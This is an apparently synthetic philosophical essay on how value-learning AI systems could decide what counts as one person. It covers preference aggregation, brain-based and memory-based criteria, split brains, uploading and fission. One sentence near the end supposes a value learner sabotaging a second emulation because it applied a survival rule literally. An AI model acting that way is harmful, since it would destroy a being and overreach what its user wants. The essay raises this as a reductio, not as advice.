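# How value-learning systems should define an individual human

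## What value learning is, and where it needs a definition of a person

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, statements or brains, and then act on what they infer. Programmers supply evidence about people and a procedure for turning that evidence into goals, rather than writing the goals in advance. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) describes the task as building machines that learn human values and then act on them, and objects that no proposal had yet given a satisfactory account of what those values are.

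Much of the later debate concerns the word "values", but the word "human" also raises a problem. A system that learns from people has to treat its evidence as coming from some number of separate people, so it needs a rule for where one person ends and the next begins. This rule, called an individuation criterion, determines what counts as one person, both at a single moment and over time. The rule goes unnoticed when the system learns from one user, in one body, over one afternoon. It starts to affect what the system learns when the evidence is forty years of someone's diaries, or comes from two exact copies of one mind.

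### How a system can learn what people want

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour yields the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches somebody act and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world, under which those actions would make sense. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 description of the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". But people often don't act optimally. Sotala describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one holding two treats and the other five, knowing that she will get the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five. A system that assumed they were acting optimally would infer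 that they prefer two treats to five.

Developers of chatbots commonly ask people to compare answers instead. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model r, which gives every answer a score. They usually assume that a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so A is more likely to be chosen the further its score is above B's. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In the simplest version, r scores answers with no record of who rated them.

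Extrapolated volition aims at what people would want with more knowledge and reflection. The best-known version is the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A system following it would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*). It would do this for all of humanity, find the desires that converge, and derive its goals from them. That essay criticizes the extrapolation as loosely defined, which is fair because CEV is closer to a statement of intent than to a procedure anyone could run.

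### A sum over persons

With some simplification, one formula covers all of this:

W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x)

Here x is an outcome the system could bring about, and i runs over a list of persons. The number uᵢ(x) is how much person i wants x, which the system estimates from data Dᵢ. The weight wᵢ sets how much that person counts, and the system tries to maximise the total, W. Combining people's preferences like this is a form of aggregation, and a well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports doing it by addition. CEV fits the formula least well because it looks for agreement instead of adding preferences, but it also has to start from somebody's wants.

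The formula assumes that i is already defined, so whoever writes the program has already made some decisions about persons, including which data belong to the same i. Suppose two flatmates share a music account, and the system is meant to learn whether the listener prefers jazz or metal. Each flatmate makes ten choices. One picks jazz nine times, and the other picks metal nine times. If the system keeps a separate file for each flatmate and uses the probability rule above, it calculates a gap in score of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of jazz for the first and an equal gap in favour of metal for the second. If it keeps a single file, that file contains ten choices of each, and the calculated gap is zero, which implies that the listener has no preference even though both flatmates have strong ones.

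More data of the same kind would not help. If chance decides who picks up the phone each time, two listeners with firm tastes would produce the same record of choices as one listener with no preference. Passwords or times of day might reveal two clusters of behaviour, but the second cluster could be another person or the same person at weekends. Turchin and Denkenberger's *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* reports a related result by Stuart Armstrong, who showed that observed behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how well that person plans, so a learner needs an assumption from outside the data. A definition of where one person ends and another begins looks like another such assumption.

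If a value-learning system sorted its data by preference and counted each consistent cluster as a person, it would treat someone before and after a conversion as two people, and would merge strangers who happen to agree. People often change their values without anyone thinking they have become someone else. A designer who finds these results absurd needs a sorting rule based on something other than preferences.

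Designers must also decide how many entries the list has. If a criterion splits one entry into two, each with the same u and a weight of 1, the total contains 2u instead of u, and that person's preferences count twice as much. A criterion that merges two entries has the opposite effect.

Giving everybody the same weight also requires choosing a unit. One weight per brain, one per continuous set of memories and one per year of life are all equal weightings, and they can lead to different recommendations. In principle, a designer could correct an inflated count by giving each of two duplicates a weight of one half, but she would first have to know which entries are duplicates of each other, which is what the criterion for a person was meant to determine.

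Some of these problems disappear when a system serves a single user. Gabriel concentrates on this case when he asks whether AI should follow a person's instructions, intentions or interests. The sum then has only one term, so its weight doesn't matter. But the system still has to decide which data to attribute to that user. An assistant that has served its user for decades has to decide whether an instruction from the early years is still hers, in the sense that the assistant has reason to follow it now.

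### The person inside the preference

So far the person has been a label on uᵢ. The person also appears inside uᵢ, because most of what people want refers to themselves. For wants of this kind, who gets the thing matters more than what the thing is. A hungry woman, for example, wants to be the one who eats. If she hoped for bread and gets soup, she still gains something, but if a stranger gets the bread, she gains nothing.

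This makes it hard to separate a preference from the person who has it. A machine that copied the woman's preference word for word would have its own eating as a goal. To be useful to her, it must turn "I eat" into "she eats", and it must have a description that identifies her in every outcome it considers. Let cᵢ(x) be what happens to person i in outcome x, and s(x) everything else about that outcome. Then uᵢ(x) has the form vᵢ(cᵢ(x), s(x)), and cᵢ(x) has no definite value until a criterion determines which of the people in x is i. A name and a face are enough to identify her for lunch today, but they may not be enough for what she wants to happen in fifty years. She is unlikely to be able to help, because people can often say what they want for their future without being able to say what would make some future person *them*.

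In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), Gómez Emilsson, a consciousness researcher, gives an example of this gap. Someone whose only aim is to be as happy as possible is offered a machine that will make a completely new copy of him in exchange for a year of his life. He cannot tell from his aim alone whether to accept. Unless he only cares about replication, he also needs a view on whether the copy's happiness would be his own. A value learner that had estimated his aim perfectly would have the same problem.

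The argument does not apply to every preference. If someone wants there to be less suffering, no matter whose, cᵢ plays no special part in that preference, and a machine can adopt it unchanged. A mother's wish for her son to recover is different because it is about a particular person other than herself, and the system must be able to track him. For a person whose strongest wants are impersonal, most of the difficulty is again outside the function, in the list and the weights. I doubt that many people are like that, but this is an empirical question, and the argument should not assume the answer.

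### How far researchers have taken up the question

Few writers on AI safety have explicitly asked about individuation. Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed the work of 22 authors up to the beginning of 2019 and sorted the theories by how complex human values are in each theory, whether it places values in the brain or in behaviour, and whether it applies to any mind or only to human ones. None of these scales concerns how to tell one holder of values from another.

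The Future of Life Institute conversation comes closer. Its host, Lucas Perry, argues that identity bears on alignment even in the narrow sense of getting AI to learn human preferences, because it affects whether people are making the AI for themselves or for the world. He suggests that advanced systems might belong among the beneficiaries if they turn out to be conscious. He also holds that people's views of identity change how much weight they give to the preferences of other creatures. These points concern the length of the list in the formula and the weights wᵢ.

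Gómez Emilsson adds that if past, present and future all exist equally, each moment of experience could count as a separate individual. The list would then be enormously longer, since a single day would contain a very large number of individuals.

Perry recalls a survey in which readers of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* chose among futures with superintelligent AI. The future in which AIs replace humanity as its worthy descendants came fifth. Perry attributes the preference for human-centred futures to the common belief that a person is one life from birth to death, and he expects that public education about identity would change the answers considerably. He offers no evidence for this, and people can object to being replaced without holding any theory of identity. But if he is even partly right, people's stated preferences already contain their assumptions about what a person is, and a system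 that learns those preferences also learns the assumptions.

### What "the same person" can mean

In ordinary speech, "the same person" can mean several things, including numerical identity (being one thing and not two) and qualitative identity (being exactly alike). The philosopher David Pearce, the other guest in that conversation, gives the example of a molecular duplicate, which would match the original in every detail, though there would still be two of them. Both relations matter in value learning, at different points. One estimate of u may predict the original and the duplicate equally well, at least until their lives diverge, but benefiting one does not by itself benefit the other. Whether they count as one entry on the list or two remains open.

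The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that people often confuse changing with ceasing to exist. When friends say that a woman is "not the same person" since her illness, they mean that she has changed in some important way, which presupposes that she still exists. A value-learning system that took such remarks literally might close her record and start one for a new person.

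Counting people at a moment also differs from following them through time. The encyclopedia compares the first to asking how many characters are on the stage, and the second to asking which characters from the opening of the story have survived to the end. It warns against the labels "synchronic identity" and "diachronic identity" because they suggest two kinds of identity, when there are only two situations in which to count. The length of the list at a given date depends on the count at that moment. Sorting the data requires both counting people and following them, since Dᵢ may span decades and, as with the flatmates, two people may be adding data to one file on the same evening.

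Neither is the same as the practical task of finding out who is who. If a criminal's fingerprints are just like yours, a court may reasonably conclude that he is you, but having your fingerprints is not what it takes to be you. You could survive without fingers, and somebody else could have the same prints. In practice, a system would use logins, faces and voices, which work well in everyday cases, but these too are only evidence of who someone is, which some criterion has to determine.

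Last, individuation, or telling one person from another, is separate from standing, or whether someone's preferences count at all. Gabriel asks whether a system that learns values from behaviour should draw on everyone or leave out people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable; his examples are sociopaths and fundamentalists. His question is about standing, because nobody doubts that each of these people is one person. Some philosophers argue that two people can share a single organism in cases of partial twinning. The doubt there is about individuation, because one can be certain that the wishes expressed deserve a hearing without knowing whether they come from one person or two.

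Three criteria are worth testing against hard cases. Under the brain criterion, a person is one human brain, for as long as it functions. Under the memory criterion, a person is one chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits, whatever carries it. Under the culture criterion, a person's ideas and norms identify them, so people who share those ideas and norms are partly or wholly one unit.

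The memory criterion is a psychological view of personal identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have accepted some version of this kind of view. The brain criterion is closer to the rival views, which define identity by a physical relation between the earlier and the later person. The culture criterion has no counterpart among the main answers in the encyclopedia. It groups people by similarity, while the other criteria are based on the continuity of a single thing through time. It therefore comes close to allowing strangers who agree to share an entry, which seemed absurd when people were sorted by preference.

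## The person as a physical brain

Under the brain criterion, the flatmates who share a music account are two people because they have two brains, even though their choices are stored in one file and they might come to like the same music. A designer who adopts the criterion identifies persons by listing functioning human brains, which she can do without knowing what anyone wants. This avoids the results that seemed absurd when a system sorted people by preference, such as treating the convert as two people.

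The rule needs more detail before anyone could program it. Philosophers who define a person by a physical thing disagree about whether that thing is the whole living body, the brain, or only the part of the brain that makes consciousness possible.

### How much of the body is the person?

The widest answer is animalism, which Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes as the view that each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. Because an organism's matter comes and goes, he suggests that it stays the same organism as long as its internal organisation continues to a sufficient degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animalists believe that a past or future being is you if and only if it is the same animal as you, so sharing your memories or character is not enough.

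In *An Argument for Animalism*, Eric Olson (2003) defends the view that each of us is a human animal. A human animal occupies the place where you are. It has a healthy brain, so it can presumably think, and its thoughts would be the ones you are having now. Anyone who denies that you are this animal must accept one of three unattractive claims: that there are no human animals, that human animals cannot think, or that you are not the thing that is thinking there. Someone who holds that a person is a brain can try to soften the second claim by saying that the animal thinks only because its brain does, much as a car is noisy because its engine is.

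Jeff McMahan's embodied mind account is much narrower than animalism. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, places McMahan among philosophers who think people survive as long as the physical basis of their consciousness does. Peter Unger defended a similar view in 1990 but included the physical basis of other core capacities, such as reasoning. For Unger, someone could lose every memory and change personality completely without ceasing to exist, as long as the physical basis of those capacities survived.

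These views give different answers about a patient whose brain stem still runs her breathing and heartbeat but who will never be conscious again. Animalists say that she is still there. On McMahan's account, she no longer exists, although her body is alive. If a person is a whole functioning brain, the answer depends on whether regulating breathing counts as functioning, even though it cannot express a preference. A value learner needs an answer to know whether her earlier wishes about treatment concern someone the treatment can still affect. Sauchelli also mentions a version of animalism on which a person need not be a *living* organism, so a corpse still counts, and a system built on that version would have to include the dead among the individuals it recognizes.

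### The case for counting brains

A designer who wants a usable rule could argue for defining a person as a functioning brain. Brains can be counted, because almost every living human body contains exactly one. They are hard to duplicate, so people can't gain extra weight in the total by copying themselves. Choices also come from the brain, so a system that tries to explain someone's choices will end up studying it anyway. If all this is true, the list of functioning brains is well defined, and each brain on it is the source of its own preferences.

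Shiller's paper gives a good reason to think that counting brains is a sensible way to count human minds. He calls a mind "enbrained" to the degree that dedicated pieces of hardware carry out its main functions. Human minds are fairly enbrained: each brain runs one mind, no mind moves from brain to brain, and regions such as the visual cortex keep the same job for years. In a data centre, by contrast, one processor handles requests from many users, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. Counting hardware is therefore useless for counting the programs on a server.

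Brains and minds could still fail to match one to one. Shiller imagines a program that borrows idle circuits from the brains of sleeping volunteers and uses them for one central computation. If that computation amounted to a mind, it would be an extra mind with no brain of its own. This is far-fetched, but milder versions of the problem already exist in patients whose brains surgeons have divided and in twins born with connected brains.

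Brains are hard to duplicate with today's technology. This makes the brain a convenient unit but doesn't show that people are brains, just as a passport number can be convenient and hard to forge without being the person it identifies. The advantage would disappear if engineers learned to emulate brains and the criterion counted the emulations, since one person could then appear on the list many times.

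The claim about choices is the strongest of the three, but it proves less than it seems to. Brains also produce reflexes and sleepwalking, so tracing a movement to a brain does not show that the movement expresses a preference. Choices also have causes outside the brain, such as the rain that leads a man to buy an umbrella. The brain is distinctive because it combines the sight of the rain, the price and his dislike of getting wet into one action. This is a good reason to treat an ordinary brain as one chooser, but a weaker one when the two halves of a brain cannot exchange information.

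### A learner that starts from brains

June Ku has written a learner of this kind in program code, called MetaEthical.AI. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, neither of which exists. She aims to define exactly what a system should compute, so that engineers can later look for approximations.

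The program takes as input a model of the world and a set of models of brains. Whoever supplies the set must therefore decide, before the program starts, which pieces of matter make up one brain. Each brain in the set later contributes one set of preferences.

Each brain model describes which states of the brain cause which others. The program then looks for a decision algorithm that the brain implements, meaning a description in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of bare physical states. Let b be a state of the brain, T the step by which the brain moves to its next state, D the corresponding step of the decision algorithm, and f a translation from brain states into states of that algorithm. Leaving out some detail, a successful translation satisfies

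f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

for every b. In words, it makes no difference whether one lets the brain take its next step and then translates the result, or translates first and lets the algorithm take the step.

Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku lists further requirements in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The best algorithm describes the brain's behavior in highly compressed form and explains as much of that behavior as possible. It also has coherent probabilities and chooses sensible means to its ends.

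This produces a model of how a person actually decides, including their faults, but Ku wants the preferences the person would reach if they decided better by their own standards for what to value. The program therefore simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their preferences. It gives a continuation more weight if it is likely, satisfies those standards well, and scores highly on what Ku calls Agential Identity. The program then restates each brain's preferences in terms of events in the world, so they can be compared, and applies a social welfare function, a rule that combines them into one ranking. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity among the brains.

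Ku likens Agential Identity to personal identity and says that it keeps the program from learning the dispositions of a stranger. Every hypothetical continuation of a person starts from the same brain, so the system cannot use that brain to identify which continuations have drifted too far. Ku therefore tests whether a person's values changed because her own standards led her to change them, or because of noise, bias or mere association. MetaEthical.AI counts people by their brains but follows them into hypothetical futures by their psychology. If it used the brain for both, it would have no basis for discounting a future in which random disturbances had replaced everything a person cared about.

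The proposal is far from practical. Ku says one quantity in it is uncomputable and would need an approximation, and the rest may be "super-duper exponentially exponential" in complexity. A reader also pointed out that her method ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed to rank gambles as well.

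A more basic objection is that the brain has no separate store of values for a system to find. Circuits for reward and emotion contribute to what people want, but a love of poetry also involves language and memory, perhaps including memories of a particular teacher. Someone who grew up among careful drivers may drive carefully without any neuron, or small group of neurons, that encodes a rule to do so. If values are spread through everything a brain has learned, extracting them might require copying the whole brain.

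Ku's method can answer part of this objection. The translation f applies to states of the whole brain, so a preference may correspond to a pattern across billions of cells rather than to a single location. The harder problem is that several algorithms may fit a brain about equally well but imply different preferences. Ku's requirements of coherence and rationality help to choose among them, but they are assumptions she brings to the data, as Stuart Armstrong's result about behaviour would lead one to expect. The objection is weaker against the brain criterion itself, because a brain could be one person even if nobody could ever separate its values from the rest of it.

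In the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a reader objects that human desires depend on their surroundings, much as a thermostat's goal does. A simple thermostat opens and closes a switch, and nobody can tell from the thermostat alone whether its goal is a warmer or a cooler room, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replies that people's brains, unlike thermostats, reason about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning makes their thoughts refer to things outside. Even if her reply fails, the objection doesn't show that surroundings help define the individual, since two thermostats are separate devices whatever they are connected to.

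Another objection is that the brain makes up only about two per cent of the body's weight, and the rest of the body appears to have goals too. It keeps blood sugar and acidity within narrow limits, fights infections and closes wounds, mostly without the person being aware of it. If steering towards a target is a sign of preference, a system that models only brains will miss thousands of preferences. Ignoring the body can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash ought to account for how different impacts injure people, and for the fact that a dancer may be especially anxious about her knees.

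But the dancer's knees matter here because *she* cares about them. Their condition is part of what happens to her in each outcome, and a system can learn a lot of anatomy without putting knees on the list. The objection raises a separate problem only where the body's goals conflict with the person's. If she takes a pill to lower a fever from an infection, there may be medical reasons against it, but hardly anyone would say that the pill overrides her immune system's wishes. Animalists have more reason to hesitate, since the immune system is as much a part of the animal as the brain is. They can still say that only some of what an animal does expresses a preference.

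### Transplants, divided brains and joined twins

Imagine that surgeons exchange the brains of two women, Mary and Jane. Sauchelli reports that many people believe Mary would wake up in Jane's body, which seems to refute the view that Mary is an animal. Metapsychology's review of Olson's book, *The Human Animal*, explains that Olson can hold this view and still agree that Mary moves, because the brain stem, which is essential to keeping an organism alive, moves with the rest of the brain. Exchanging only the cerebrums, the large upper parts of the brain, and leaving each brain stem in place would test the view better.

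According to Olson's theory, Mary is still in her old body, but she has Jane's memories and mistakenly believes she is Jane. According to McMahan's, Mary has Jane's body. A system that had served Mary for years would have to decide which of the two patients could still give it instructions. If it followed Olson's animalism, it would choose the woman with Mary's face, who doesn't know where Mary lives and may not want anything that Mary wanted. This is a serious drawback in value learning, where a system identifies Mary in order to find out what she wants and do it.

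Some animalists try to avoid this result. In *Animalism and Brains*, Alexander Pruss argues that a human animal could plausibly survive the loss of everything except its brain, so animalists could accept that people go where their brains go. Another question is what a detached brain is before surgeons transplant it. Olson (2016) calls it a "remnant person". It seems able to think, but if people are animals, it appears to be a new person who began to exist when the brain was removed and will cease to exist when surgeons put it into another head. Olson admits that this problem has no really satisfying solution, but argues that it is just as bad for animalism's main rival.

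Split-brain patients are people whose corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two hemispheres, was cut to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left one controls speech. In experiments that began in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others briefly showed these patients a word to the left of the point they were looking at, so that only the right hemisphere received it. The patients typically said they had seen nothing. Yet they could use their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to pick out the object that the word named.

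In one case the hemispheres also gave different answers about what the patient wanted. Gazzaniga and his colleagues tested a teenager, known as P.S., whose right hemisphere had an unusual command of language. When they asked what job he would like, he said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. When they asked only his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with lettered tiles. A value learner that recorded both answers would have to treat them either as one person's mixed feelings or as the ambitions of two people.

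Sperry concluded that the operation had left his patients with two streams of consciousness. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report, equally well in speech or with either hand, that a shape had appeared anywhere in the visual field and roughly where it was. But they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group inferred that perception was divided while the conscious agent remained one. Critics replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements that the other starts, and that connections below the cortex survive the operation. Two patients are too few to settle the matter, and brains may reorganise in the years after surgery. The older experiments do show that information fails to cross between the hemispheres, but that is not obviously enough to make two people, and outside the laboratory these patients mostly act as one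 person.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head, are a difficult case for defining a person as a physical brain because their two brains are connected. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, structures that relay signals from the senses. Their family and doctors have described each girl responding to things that only the other could see or feel. In one account, Krista was eating ketchup, and Tatiana, who dislikes it, tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Most of this evidence comes from relatives, doctors and journalists, and little comes from controlled experiments, so it is uncertain how much the twins share. But the ketchup story is also evidence that they are two people, because one girl enjoyed the taste and the other did not.

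It is hard to tell where one twin's brain ends and the other's begins, and hard to sort their data. Tatiana may grimace because of something Krista is eating. A system could correctly record the twins as two people and still need to account for the possibility that whatever it gives one sister will affect the other. By contrast, twins with two heads on a single trunk clearly have separate brains, but biologists could disagree about whether they are one organism.

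| Case | Whole organism | Whole brain | Part that sustains consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently unconscious patient with a working brain stem | 1 | 1 if the brain stem's work counts as functioning, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Mary and Jane after exchanging cerebrums | 2, each in her old body | 2, but unclear who is who | 2, each in a new body |
| Split-brain patient | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Krista and Tatiana Hogan | 2 | 2, unless the bridge makes them one organ | 2, perhaps with some shared machinery |
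| Twins with two heads and one trunk | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |

Defining a person as the whole organism leaves only one count in this table in doubt, but it handles the case of Mary and Jane poorly. The whole-brain definition counts a split-brain patient as one person, but it ignores how well the parts of the brain communicate. McMahan's account is closer to what most people care about, but it makes the number of persons depend on an unfinished science of consciousness. If split-brain surgery, a treatment for epilepsy, does create two streams of consciousness, a designer who counts them separately would give the patient two votes.

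### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats whether an upload would be conscious separately from whether it would be the same person. To address consciousness, he imagines replacing a brain's components one at a time with artificial parts that affect their neighbours exactly as the originals did. The patient would behave as before. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that the patient's consciousness would remain than that it would vanish or fade. If it vanished at one replacement, a single neuron would have made the difference between being conscious and not, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the patient would at some stage have lost much of his experience while insisting that nothing had changed.

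This does not settle whether the upload is the same person as the original. Like the molecular duplicate in Pearce's example, it could have the same kinds of conscious states as the original and still be a different person.

The argument that uploading can preserve the person uses the same gradual procedure. Surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work, and after 100 months no biological brain is left. Daveₙ is the patient after n months.

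1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If a is b, and b is c, then a is c.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Rejecting the conclusion would normally mean rejecting the first premise and saying that one of the monthly operations kills Dave. Chalmers replies that each operation could replace as little as one neuron, and if that could kill Dave, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people all the time. A critic can still say that Dave survives to a lesser degree each month, since the reasoning resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. But then it is unclear why the normal replacement of matter in the brain isn't slowly killing everyone as well.

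Chalmers then speeds up the procedure. If Dave survives it over years, he should survive it over hours, and it is hard to see why doing it in seconds would be different. The limiting case is to replace the whole brain at once.

One objection is that an upload is only a copy. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts an emulation, creating a DigiDave alongside the original BioDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps the house and the friends, and that DigiDave is somebody else. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it seems odd that destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Scanning a brain and destroying it would therefore kill its owner, however well the emulation worked.

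Some philosophers accept the odd result and say that a person survives as whatever later being continues him most closely, which is DigiDave once BioDave is gone. Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks defenders of uploading do better to treat the harmless scan as branching. They can follow Derek Parfit and say that Dave survives as both, in the sense of survival worth caring about, even though one man cannot be identical to two. Chalmers recommends that those who think an upload is a copy say that the intermediate stages matter. For example, a ship whose planks are replaced over the years is plausibly the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

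That reply seems to suit a physical criterion well. In the gradual procedure, Dave always has a working organ in his head, and almost all of it was there a month before. In an instant scan, only information passes from the brain to the computer. Someone who thinks of the brain as an organ with a certain job can therefore accept that Dave₁₀₀ is Dave and still regard DigiDave as a copy, while someone who insists on human tissue has to deny that either is Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person survives gradual uploading and unsure about instant uploading, although his instincts favour survival there too.

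The choice of hardware may matter too. Chalmers allows the replacement parts to be circuits inside the skull or processes in a computer that communicates with the brain. If people last only as long as the physical basis of their consciousness, Shiller's work suggests that dedicated circuits could sustain one continuing individual, while ordinary servers might sustain no lasting individual, because the components running the processes may change from moment to moment. Dave might not notice the difference. Shiller accepts that some readers will take this as a reason to reject theories that tie people to hardware.

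A value learner faces the question as soon as Dave asks whether he should have the procedure. He wants to be alive in fifty years. If the system counts only human brains made of living tissue, it should advise him against it. If he goes ahead, it will have to close his record at some point during the 100 months, though his plans and instructions carry on as before and no month stands out as the right one. Expert opinion would not help it much. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a related case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that he dies. Among those who favoured a biological theory of identity, the figures were 12 and 70 per cent.

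Chalmers expects most people to become convinced that gradual uploading is survival once friends and relatives who have gone through it report that they are still there. People probably would believe this, but an upload that reproduced Dave's behaviour exactly would say it was Dave whether or not he had survived, so the system could not use that report to determine which view was correct.

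## The person as a chain of memories and character

Under the memory criterion, Dave's file stays open through all 100 months of his operation because each month he remembers the month before, carries out plans he made then, and has much the same temperament. These connections are enough to make him one person, whether neurons or silicon store his memories. The criterion is much older than the idea of uploading, and philosophers reached its present form by fixing problems in a simpler rule.

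### From Locke's test to overlapping chains

John Locke argued in the 1690s that a person extends as far back in time as their consciousness of past actions. He imagined the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, entering the body of a cobbler. Locke thought the result would be the same person as the prince, and answerable only for what the prince had done. The simplest rule to draw from this is that a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences.

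People forget most of what they do, which would be a problem for a value learner that decided whether an old instruction was the user's own by whether she remembered giving it. If she has no memory of a Tuesday last spring, this test implies that someone else lived through that day.

In 1785 Thomas Reid showed that the memory test also contradicts itself. His example is an officer who was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy flag in his first campaign, and became a general late in life. When he took the flag, he remembered the flogging. As a general, he remembers taking the flag but has forgotten the flogging. According to the test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is impossible because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

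The usual repair is to let memories form a chain. The general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered being the boy, so all three are the same person even though the general does not remember being the boy. Parfit (1973) distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from continuity, which consists of a chain of such links. Someone who cannot remember an earlier day is not connected to it by memory, but there is still continuity of memory if on each day in between they could remember the day before.

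Parfit's version also counts beliefs, intentions and lasting traits of character as links, along with memories. A single link should not be enough, so each step in the chain has to be strong. In *Reasons and Persons*, his best-known statement of the view, Parfit (1984) treats two days as strongly connected if there are at least half as many direct links between them as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

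With enough time, this rule allows somebody to change almost completely. Suppose a woman keeps 99.99 per cent of her links from each day to the next and loses the rest at random. After forty years, or 14,600 days, about 23 per cent of the original links remain (0.9999 to the power of 14,600). The rule counts her as one person throughout because the connection from each day to the next was always very strong. But it would also count her as one person if only 60 per cent of the links survived each night, which would leave less than one per cent after ten days. Most people would hesitate to call that ordinary survival.

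A designer would have to choose other settings besides the threshold of one half. Sauchelli points out that psychological theories differ over which mental states count, how many must persist, whether they need to form a larger structure such as a life story, and what must cause them to persist. Parfit accepts any cause. A designer who agreed would count an upload as a continuation of Dave. Requiring the normal cause, a living brain, would bring the definition close to the brain criterion.

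Parfit doesn't think the facts settle every such choice. He compares people to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the same members, the same name and the same rules. If the old rules don't cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even though we know everything about it. He calls such questions empty. A person who keeps only some of their links could be a case of this kind. A program must still either add new data to the old file or open another. If Parfit is right, whoever sets the threshold is choosing a convention and ought to defend it by its effects on the people concerned.

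### Butler's circle

Joseph Butler had objected to Locke's account on different grounds in 1736, arguing that memory presupposes personal identity and so cannot constitute it. A man who has read many books about Everest may come to believe he remembers standing on the summit. We say he only seems to remember it, because he was never there. But "he was never there" means that the person who stood on the summit was somebody else, and memory was supposed to explain that kind of fact.

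If a value-learning system must identify whose experience a memory records before it can classify the memory as genuine, it cannot use memories to determine how many people there are.

The standard answer, which Sydney Shoemaker proposed in 1970, is to replace memory with quasi-memory. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit, defines this as a memory of something that may or may not be one's own past experience. Somebody quasi-remembers an event if they seem to remember experiencing it, someone did experience it, and that experience caused the apparent memory in the right way. If surgeons could copy the trace of Ann's holiday in a lighthouse into Ben's brain, Ben would quasi-remember the lighthouse without having been there. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories too, but the definition doesn't require the rememberer to be the person who had the experience. The man with the books has no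 quasi-memory of the summit, because no climber's experience left a trace in his brain in the right way.

The answer works, but it now depends heavily on the words "in the right way". Ann's biographer can describe the lighthouse vividly, and Ann's experience is one cause of his description. If reading her diary counted as a right way, he would be slightly connected to her, and so would a chatbot with the diary in its memory. Someone who accepts any cause has to rely on the number of links to distinguish biographers from their subjects. That is probably good enough for biographers, but it is less clear that it is good enough for a machine that has recorded everything Ann has said for forty years.

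### When one chain becomes two

Two successors can both continue one person, but they cannot both be identical to him. Suppose the machine that scans Dave destroys his brain and starts two emulations from the scan, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Each remembers Dave's childhood and intends to finish his book. If continuing Dave made each of them identical to him, they would also be identical to each other, which they are not, since one can be asleep while the other is awake.

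One reply, following Parfit's view of identity, is that Dave does not survive, because a person persists only if no rival is related to them in the same way. This rule restores consistency, but it again makes Dave's survival depend on somebody else, since he would have lived on in Oslo if the Lima computer had failed to start. A system that knows Dave wants to survive and applies the rule literally would have a reason to sabotage the second emulation, even if doing so made no difference to the first. It's hard to believe Dave wants this.

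David Lewis replied in 1976 that there were two people all along. On his view, a person is a whole series of person-stages, and the two series share their stages before the scan, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. As Gustafsson explains, the relation that joins the stages can rest on psychological, physical or phenomenal connectedness, so someone who identifies people by their brains can give the same reply. For a value learner, this conveniently means that everything Dave did before the scan belongs in both files.

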